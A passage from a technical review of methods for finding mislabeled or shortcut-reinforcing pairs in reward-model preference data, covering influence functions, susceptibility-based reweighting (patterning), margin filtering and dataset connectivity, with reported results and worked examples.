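Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the training pair's loss, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. $H$ accounts for how much a change in the model would raise the loss on the other pairs. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss.

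The result depends heavily on the validation set. Suppose the better response is short in every validation pair. A training pair whose chosen response is much longer tends to raise the reward for length, which raises the validation loss, so its influence is positive even if its label is correct.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. After training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs, they computed each pair's influence on a validation set in which the chosen responses were helpful and short. A randomly chosen altered pair had a higher influence than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 80% of the time. In a similar experiment with sycophancy, the figure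 was 71%.

One baseline ranked pairs by the reward model's confidence in the recorded label, which is equivalent to ranking them by reward margin. This and the other statistical baselines reached only about 60%. The model had trained on the pairs four times, so it may have memorized many of the altered labels, in which case their margins would look normal.

The researchers also applied the method to the original labels. Of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence, people judged that 47 had the wrong label, 38 had the right label, and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they judged that 13 had the wrong label. The 38 correctly labeled pairs aren't necessarily errors of the method, because a correctly labeled pair can still teach a model to reward length, but reversing every label the method flags would be a mistake.

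A less specific validation set seems to be less useful. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) computed each training pair's influence on 100 ordinary validation pairs, then removed the most harmful training pairs from a dataset of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. The largest accuracy gain, 1.5% after removing a tenth of the data, was not statistically significant. This small experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the summaries without the posts they summarized, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit in other settings.

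### Susceptibility

A related measure, the *susceptibility*, avoids the table of second derivatives. *Structural Inference* (2025) used it to study small language models, and Wang and colleagues applied it to reward models in *Patterning in Practice*. They look at many slightly different versions of the trained model, all of which still fit the training data well, and check whether the versions that fit a given pair better do better or worse on a benchmark. The susceptibility of pair $j$ is

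$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}_w\big[\phi(w),\; \ell_j(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the list of model weights, which varies from version to version, $\phi$ is the loss on the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. A positive value means giving the pair more weight in training would raise the benchmark loss.

Suppose three versions of a model have losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. On one training pair, their losses relative to the average are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The version that fits this pair best does worst on Hard. The covariance between the two sets of losses is −0.0067, and the susceptibility is its negative, +0.0067, as one might expect for a pair that rewards length.

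### Pairs whose loss cannot change

If a pair's loss is the same in every version of the model, it contributes nothing to the covariance. That leaves only the average training loss, so the susceptibility is $\operatorname{Cov}_w[\phi, L]$ for every such pair.

Wang and colleagues found that 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs in their training data, version 0.2 of the Skywork dataset, were cut off before the end of the prompt. The "chosen" and "rejected" texts in these pairs were therefore identical, so the reward margin was zero and the loss 0.693, whatever the model's weights. All 2,504 pairs had susceptibilities of 0.00048 for Easy, −0.00192 for Normal and 0.00047 for Hard. The researchers removed these pairs, leaving 74,508.

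Well-fitted pairs should behave similarly, because their loss hardly changes either. If a pair's margin varies between −1 and 1 across versions of the model, its loss varies between 1.31 and 0.31. If the margin varies between 5 and 7, the loss varies only between 0.007 and 0.001. For small changes in the margin $m_j$,

$$\chi_j \approx \operatorname{Cov}_w[\phi, L] + \big(1 - \sigma(m_j)\big)\operatorname{Cov}_w[\phi, m_j].$$

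The factor $1 - \sigma(m_j)$ is the gradient weight, which is close to zero for a well-fitted pair. The susceptibility of such a pair should therefore be close to the shared value, whether the model fitted the pair by quality or by length. This is an inference from the definition, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. It assumes that the margin on a well-fitted pair doesn't vary much more than the margins on other pairs.

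The truncated pairs also show that a small margin isn't enough to make a pair informative. Their gradient weight is 0.5, but their margin can't change, so the last covariance is zero. A pair is useful only if its loss responds to the margin and its margin responds to the feature in question.

### What researchers have measured about margins

Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison of reward margins with susceptibilities. It should be easy to make, since they computed the loss on every pair and the margin can be calculated from the loss. The closest measurements concern influence functions and DPO.

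Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared implicit reward margins with influence on UltraFeedback pairs. They used a simplified measure of influence that ignores curvature, and reversed its sign so that higher values are better. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.67, so pairs with larger margins tended to help more on the validation set, and pairs with small or negative margins tended to help less or do harm.

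At first this seems to contradict the idea that well-fitted pairs have little influence, especially as their formula for influence contains the same gradient weight. But implicit margins often cluster near zero, so perhaps few were large enough for the gradient weight to vanish. In that range, pairs would differ mainly in whether they push the model in the same direction as the validation set. A correlation across all pairs can't show what happens at the largest margins.

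Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third on its own. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss on separate test pairs. With the highest third, the most helpful pairs by this measure, the test loss fell and then rose again. With the lowest third, the average test margin became negative. The researchers attribute these results to a validation set that imperfectly represents what people prefer.

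Margin affects influence differently for ties labeled by coin toss, because a tie with a larger margin is more useful for correcting the model. Moya and colleagues tested this in linear models by sorting ties into ten groups by absolute margin. In every group, the average reduction in reliance on the shortcut agreed with their formula within experimental uncertainty.

### Choosing between two rules that fit the same data

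Susceptibilities measure how each training example affects the model. A researcher can also use them in reverse, by specifying a change in the model and calculating how much weight each example should have to produce it. Wang and Murfet call this method patterning (*Patterning*, 2026).

They tested it on a small network that had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. Their training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned. Networks trained on the original data accepted most of these strings, so most of the networks were counting.

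The examples with the largest difference in susceptibility between the two rules were near misses. One type was a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))". Both rules reject such strings, yet adding more of them made all 100 retrained networks learn to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of each parenthesis had the opposite effect, raising average accuracy on the excluded strings from 31% to 50%.

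So examples that two rules label identically can still affect which rule a network learns. In theory, training favors whichever solution tolerates more variation in the weights, and near misses change that tolerance. The theory only partly predicted the second result. The researchers meant the almost-equal strings to make counting harder, but their measurements suggest they made nesting easier instead.

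### Reweighting the preference pairs

Wang and colleagues used patterning to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model, built on Gemma 2, less dependent on style. They did this in four steps:

1. They trained the model in the ordinary way and measured each pair's susceptibility for the losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs.
2. They chose a target of (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss, lowering the Normal loss somewhat and lowering the Hard loss.
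3. They calculated a weight for every training pair.
4. They trained a new model from the original starting point with those weights.

A model that stops using style becomes less confident on pairs where style points to the right answer. A rise in the Easy loss is therefore a sign that the change has worked, though it isn't a goal in itself.

The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu)_j,$$

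where $d\mu$ is the target, $\hat\chi$ is the table of estimated susceptibilities, with three rows and 74,508 columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The target gives three equations for 74,508 unknown weights, so a great many solutions exist. The *pseudo-inverse* $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ picks the one that changes the weights least, measured by the sum of squares.

The calculation is strictly valid only for tiny changes. The researchers used an $\alpha$ of 250, for which it predicts changes about as large as the losses themselves, so it is reliable at most for the direction of the change. They chose both the target and $\alpha$ by trying several combinations.

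The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of them were negative. Training with a negative weight would be unstable, because the model could lower the total loss without limit by misordering that pair more strongly. The researchers instead swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value, so the gradient fades once the model has learned the reversed order. They call this a heuristic because it matches the calculated gradient only at a margin of zero. At a margin of −3, the gradient from a swapped pair is only 5% as large as the one the negative weight would produce.

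### Results

The table gives accuracy before and after patterning, averaged over five training runs.

| RM-Bench prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
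| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Average accuracy over the three splits barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The gain on Hard is about the same as the largest gain SteerRM achieved by changing features inside a model.

Accuracy on Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, didn't improve. Patterning therefore seems to have reduced the reward for style without making the model better at judging content. The effect also varied by category. On general knowledge, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, and this category accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall gain on Hard. On code, the gap stayed at 44 points.

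### Is it just a penalty on length?

Pairs in which the chosen response was longer tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length explains about 5% of the variation in the weights. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with the use of lists or headings.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained another model with weights calculated from the difference in length alone. It scored 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, so it now favored the plainer response. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for patterning in the same run.

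The comparison isn't quite fair because the length-based weights were much more extreme. A pair got a weight of about −1.5 if the chosen response's length advantage was one standard deviation above average, and about 3.4 if it was one standard deviation below. Most of the patterning weights were between 0.4 and 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler version might work better. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty is very damaging, but it doesn't show that 74,508 separately calculated weights beat a well-tuned penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* does cite evidence that balancing training data by length lowers overall accuracy.

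### A side effect and its cause

The worst result was on harmless requests that sound alarming, where Easy accuracy fell by 44 points. In these Easy pairs, the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is often a short refusal. A model that has learned to penalize long answers may well score the refusal higher.

Wang and colleagues suspected that patterning had reduced the weight of similar training pairs. They searched the dataset for common refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help". When only the chosen response was a refusal, the average weight was 0.96, about the same as for the whole dataset. When only the rejected response was a refusal, it was 0.51. In 2,112 of those latter pairs, the chosen response was also more than twice as long as the refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% had their labels swapped, which trained the model to prefer the refusal.

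The prompt in one of these pairs is a request for a story scene in which two characters quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response is the scene, and the rejected one is a refusal to describe how to smother a campfire. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, and nearly all of those contained harmless requests worded to look suspicious.

Length accounted for only roughly 60% of the drop in weight. Pairs with the same length imbalance but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

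To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the harmless requests fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the overall gain on Hard was slightly larger, at 14.6 points instead of 14.2. Reweighting less than 3% of the training pairs had therefore caused about two-thirds of the drop. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between weights and refusals, because the researchers changed only the weights of the suspected pairs.

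They also tried a more detailed target, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of the five kinds of prompt. Easy accuracy on the harmless requests then fell by only 1.7 points. Overall Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points and average accuracy by 1.7, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3. With this target, they also swapped the labels of 18% of the pairs, and many of those labels were presumably correct.

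### Shortcuts that the benchmark does not contain

Some of the Skywork pairs came from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counteract style bias. In all categories except code, their susceptibilities imply that giving them more weight would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, as one would hope, and patterning gave them more weight than average. This is a useful check on the method, which had no information about where the pairs came from.

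The method was less successful with another source, Magpie Ultra. This is almost certainly the source whose marker reveals the label, because it supplies 30% of the pairs and stray chat markers appear in the rejected responses that Wang and colleagues print. With the three-loss target, its pairs kept an average weight of 0.92. The more detailed target reduced their weight because they helped more on Easy than on Hard. This puzzled the researchers, who thought the pairs looked reasonable.

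If no RM-Bench response contains the marker, relying on it will not affect a model's RM-Bench score. The susceptibilities would then miss this shortcut, however strongly the model learned it from the pairs. Influence functions have the same limitation, since they can find the source of a failure only if the failure shows up in the validation set.

### Transfer, cost and the choice of test

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three others. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points for one with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore reflect both the data and the model family. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues selected pairs for different models, the selections overlapped more within a model family than between families.

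Transfer matters because the calculation takes so much compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another full training run. Computing the weights on a small model and using them on a larger one would take considerably less compute, but the researchers transferred weights only from the 9-billion-parameter model, so they haven't shown how small the first model can be.

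The study's main weakness is that it used RM-Bench as both the target and the test. The researchers didn't train on RM-Bench pairs, but they chose the weights to change the losses on those pairs, so the weights could favor training pairs that resemble RM-Bench prompts. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing the target. It also doesn't separate style from correctness, so a small drop there shows that the model stayed about as accurate but doesn't show that it relied less on length. A stronger test would calculate the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and measure the gap between Easy and Hard on the other half.

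## Whether marginal pairs are evidence or noise

Developers often filter preference data by reward margin before training, which mostly removes marginal pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* recommended such filtering in late 2025, after a reward model scored the rejected response higher in many pairs from popular DPO datasets. Filtering often produces better assistants. But a mislabeled pair and a pair whose correct label goes against a shortcut can have the same negative margin, so a filter that removes one may also remove the other.

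### The case for discarding them

Labels are least reliable when two responses are close. In *VA-Judger* (2026), a study of reward models for video with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judgments on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, in which the two clips had similar overall quality. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text. GPT-4 compared the responses in each of 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times. It gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest margins, and for more than half in the fifth with the largest.

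In 2024, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by their mean margin over the ten reward models described earlier, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two lowest-margin groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Swapping the labels in the two lowest groups improved the results, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

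But swapping labels could also raise validation accuracy if the labels were correct and opposed a shortcut. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 60% of validation pairs, and a training group contains only pairs in which the shorter response is better. A model that learns from this group to favor short responses would score 40% on validation, and swapping the labels would raise that to 60%. GPT-4's low agreement with the labels on strongly negative pairs is better evidence that many of those labels were wrong.

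Lin and colleagues filter pairs by *preference difference*, their term for the absolute value of the reward margin. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, dropped the pairs with the smallest preference differences, trained a second reward model on the rest, and used that model to train an assistant with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the assistant's answer to the chosen response in the test data.

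| Assistant | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered subset | Share kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each subset figure is the best of several subset sizes, which inflates the results for both methods, but the filter beat random selection at nearly every size. The reward models trained on filtered pairs were about as accurate as the others on held-out pairs. They assigned a higher average probability to the recorded choices, but wider margins can raise that average even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly.

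The mathematical argument for this filter is weaker than the results. It compares the loss from one label with the average loss over many judges' labels. If judges prefer the chosen response with probability $p$ and the model's margin is $m$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)\,m$. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that pairs with a low $p$ do the most harm. But if the model's margins match the judges' preferences, so that $p = \sigma(m)$, the difference is 0 at a margin of 0, rises to 0.28 at 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at 4, so the formula doesn't justify singling out near-ties.

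Deng and colleagues filter by the explicit and implicit margins together. They convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, and combine the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A margin of −2 or below counts as a probability of zero, so one such margin is enough to exclude a pair. Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the highest combined probability, about 10% of the dataset, had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% when trained on the whole dataset. In a smaller experiment, each model trained on 2,000 pairs, and its answers were compared with an older model's. The win rate was 91% for pairs with the largest explicit margins, 83% for random pairs, 73% for pairs with margins near zero and 26% for pairs with the most negative margins.

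A pair's margin can look normal because the model has memorized its label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this by measuring difficulty only on held-out pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split the data in half three times, trained a DPO model on each half, and averaged each pair's loss over the three models that were not trained on it. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9%, and a Llama 3 model's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

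Gao and colleagues think that difficult pairs are mostly too hard for the model rather than mislabeled. On a smaller, cleaner dataset, swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, though it might have corrected some labels and spoiled others. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

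Some evidence weighs against discarding marginal pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), training on pairs with small margins gave poor results but did not make the assistant worse than it was before DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with small implicit margins and reports better reward models than a margin-based method produced. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also argues for keeping such pairs, if developers train on them in the right way.

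### What a margin cut-off removes

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. The longer response is better in 900 of them, and the shorter one is better in the other 100. Raters mislabeled 45 pairs in the first group and 5 in the second. A developer filters the data with Model B from the earlier example, which scores each response as 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × length.

For simplicity, the two responses in every pair differ by 2 units of quality and 2 units of length. A correctly labeled pair has an average margin of 2.2 if shortcut-aligned and −1.0 if shortcut-opposed. A wrong label reverses the sign. Other features add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many pairs each rule removes. The last column uses Model A, which scores only quality.

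| Pairs | Number | B: below 0 | B: below −1.5 | B: between −1 and 1 | A: below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, label right | 855 | 12 | 0 | 98 | 19 |
| Opposed, label right | 95 | 80 | 29 | 45 | 2 |
| Aligned, label wrong | 45 | 44 | 34 | 5 | 44 |
| Opposed, label wrong | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With Model B, a cut-off at zero removes 45 of the 50 wrong labels, but also 80 of the 95 correct pairs that contradict length. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to less than 1%. But the longer response is now chosen in 98% of the pairs, up from 86%, so a new model trained on them is even more likely to rely on length. Swapping the labels instead of deleting the pairs would be worse, because it would turn 80 correct labels into wrong ones that favor the longer response.

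A stricter cut-off at −1.5 still removes almost as many correct opposed pairs as wrong labels. Dropping only small absolute margins, as Lin and colleagues do, keeps about half of the correct opposed pairs but leaves 43 of the 50 wrong labels in the data. Filtering with Model A removes nearly all the wrong labels and almost none of the useful pairs, but a developer who already had Model A wouldn't need to train another reward model.

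Length is a weaker cue in most real datasets, and real reward models judge quality better than Model B does, so the losses should usually be smaller. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that length bias in the reward models behind its filter would corrupt the selection. To counter this, it balances the lengths of the responses those models train on and adds a length penalty to their training loss. This may protect pairs in which the shorter response is preferred, but not pairs that contradict a shortcut nobody has noticed.

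### What the filtering studies tested

None of the four main filtering studies reports accuracy on shortcut-opposed pairs. Wang and colleagues used three validation sets: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. They didn't split any of these sets by length or another shortcut.

Lin and colleagues came closest, with a test of sycophancy. Their filtered reward models mostly favored sycophantic answers less than the baseline did, although the results varied a lot with subset size. They found that assistants got worse when the filter kept less than about half the data, and suggested that the reward model had learned "a relatively simplified preference". One would expect a simplified preference if the filter left mostly pairs that a simple rule gets right.

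Deng and colleagues' length-adjusted win rates make it unlikely that their gains came only from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses. For the Mistral model, the raw win rate rose by 16.4 points and the length-adjusted rate by 12.0, so length probably explains some of the improvement but not most of it. However, both rates measure the assistant's answers, not how the model orders a pair in which the longer response is worse.

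Filtering can also remove evidence about skills. The Mistral model scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after ordinary DPO. Training on only the easiest half of the data lowered the score to 14.5%, partly because the model gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues read pairs of about this difficulty in their smaller dataset and found correct labels on tasks that required arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

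Some of the hardest pairs did have wrong labels. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short text about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coast at length. Discarding this pair removes a label that rewards length, so a filter can also weaken a shortcut if its model scores such pairs correctly.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to swap, then checked samples of both against human judgments. People agreed with these decisions more often than with those of older reward models. The resulting reward models resist length and formatting bias well on RM-Bench. This suggests that large-scale filtering need not strengthen these biases, though it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the filter.

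### Large margins are not enough

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why a dataset of clear preferences can still lead a model to learn the wrong rule. For any two scoring rules the model could learn, they divide the average squared difference between the rules' margins on the training pairs by the average squared difference between their scores on the test responses. The *connectivity* $\lambda$ of the training data is the lowest value of this ratio. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two rules can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test responses.

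Their theorem says that, with high probability, the accuracy of the learned model is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

for any positive $k$. Here $\Delta^*$ is the true margin of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ is larger for more flexible models and smaller for larger datasets. Larger true margins raise the first term, but if $\lambda$ is tiny, the second term makes the guarantee worthless.

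For a linear model, connectivity depends on the direction in which the training pairs differ least. The earlier dataset has nine pairs with quality and length differences of (2, 2) for every pair with (2, −2). If quality and length vary independently in the test data, each with a variance of 1, the connectivity is 0.8. A filter that removes the (2, −2) pairs reduces connectivity to 0, because the remaining pairs can't separate the weight on quality from the weight on length.

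Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear heads on a frozen Llama model with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested the heads on UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
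| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two datasets with much lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of topic similarity, and Pukdee and colleagues point out that the two weakest datasets focus on safety. A reward model also supplied the test labels, so any shortcut that model relied on would be scored as correct. In simulations, increasing connectivity helped only when the true margins were large enough, so a dataset of only near-ties would not solve the problem.

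### Collecting slight preferences

If discarding weak preferences loses information, researchers could collect more of them by asking raters to study two nearly equal responses until they find the better one. Supporters of tie training consider this risky, because a shortcut such as length is most likely to sway a judge when little else separates the responses. Length does affect people's judgments. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which adjusting for length substantially reordered a crowdsourced ranking of AI models.

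Suppose a judge gives quality a weight of 1 and, without meaning to, gives length a weight of 0.2. If the better response is 2 units better and 1 unit shorter, the judge picks it 86% of the time, compared with 88% for a judge who ignores length. If it is only 0.1 units better and 1 unit shorter, the judge picks it 47.5% of the time, compared with 52.5%. The bias reverses the majority verdict on the near-tie but hardly changes the clear preference. Near-ties also teach the model little about quality, since the responses barely differ in it.

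Choosing the winner of a tie by coin toss avoids this bias. On an exact tie, the coin toss pulls the model's length weight toward 0, whereas this judge's labels would pull it toward 0.2. The judge's labels would still improve a model with a length weight of 0.8, but they would make one with a weight of 0.1 worse.

However, someone still has to decide which pairs are ties. When the judge above calls two responses equal and one is a unit longer, the longer one is about 0.2 units worse in quality. Training on such pairs as ties teaches the model to trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge. The coin toss therefore works best on ties that a researcher has built by editing a response, or that judges have checked more carefully than the ordinary pairs.

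### Telling a wrong label from a shortcut-opposed pair

A developer who wants to remove wrong labels without losing shortcut-opposed pairs needs more than the margin. Some wrong labels are obvious to anyone who reads the pair. *RE-PO* (2025), which proposes a training method for unreliable labels, describes a prompt that asks for a single number between 1 and 14 and nothing else. The chosen response gives the correct number, then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was right.

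For less obvious cases, several new judges can label the pair again. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Measuring preference strength takes many more judges. Lin and colleagues calculate that it can take 97 labels to estimate the share of judges who prefer a response, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is realistic for a few hundred suspicious pairs but not for a whole dataset.

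Relabeling fails if the judges share the bias, because adding judges then only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Hiding the shortcut from the judges helps. A developer can remove formatting, show only the final answers to a mathematics problem, or replace each response with a list of its claims. But judges who read both responses in full will still notice which is longer. A majority vote also hides disagreement between judges who have different tastes.

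Comparing several models' predictions takes less of people's time, but the models need to differ. Under Deng and colleagues' formula, two models that each give a label an 80% chance of being right produce a combined probability of 94%, assuming their errors are independent. If both rely on length in the same way, the second model adds no information and the probability should stay at 80%. A model trained on different data, or a language model that checks the facts, would be a better second check than another reward model trained on the same pairs.

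Requiring agreement can also remove pairs that no available model judges well. In *VA-Judger*, people relabeled all 9,146 hard pairs, and Gemini then wrote an evaluation of each one. The researchers kept only the 4,436 pairs for which Gemini's verdict and detailed scores matched the human judgments, so more than half of the relabeled pairs were excluded from this stage of training.

Finally, a developer can remove the suspected shortcut and score the pair again. In the filtering example, shortening the longer response to equal length raises the average margin of correctly labeled opposed pairs from −1.0 to 0.6, while that of mislabeled aligned pairs rises only from −2.2 to −0.6. The edit also exposes mislabeled opposed pairs, which a margin cut-off usually misses, by lowering their average margin from 1.0 to −0.6.

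This test is less reliable on individual pairs. With the same random variation as before, the sign of the new margin correctly shows whether a label is right only about 73% of the time, so the test is better suited to choosing which pairs people should check. It also fails if the edit removes useful content, or if the model can't score quality accurately without length as a cue. A pair whose margin stays negative after the edit may still have a correct label, because the rejected response may have more elaborate formatting or a more confident tone as well as greater length.
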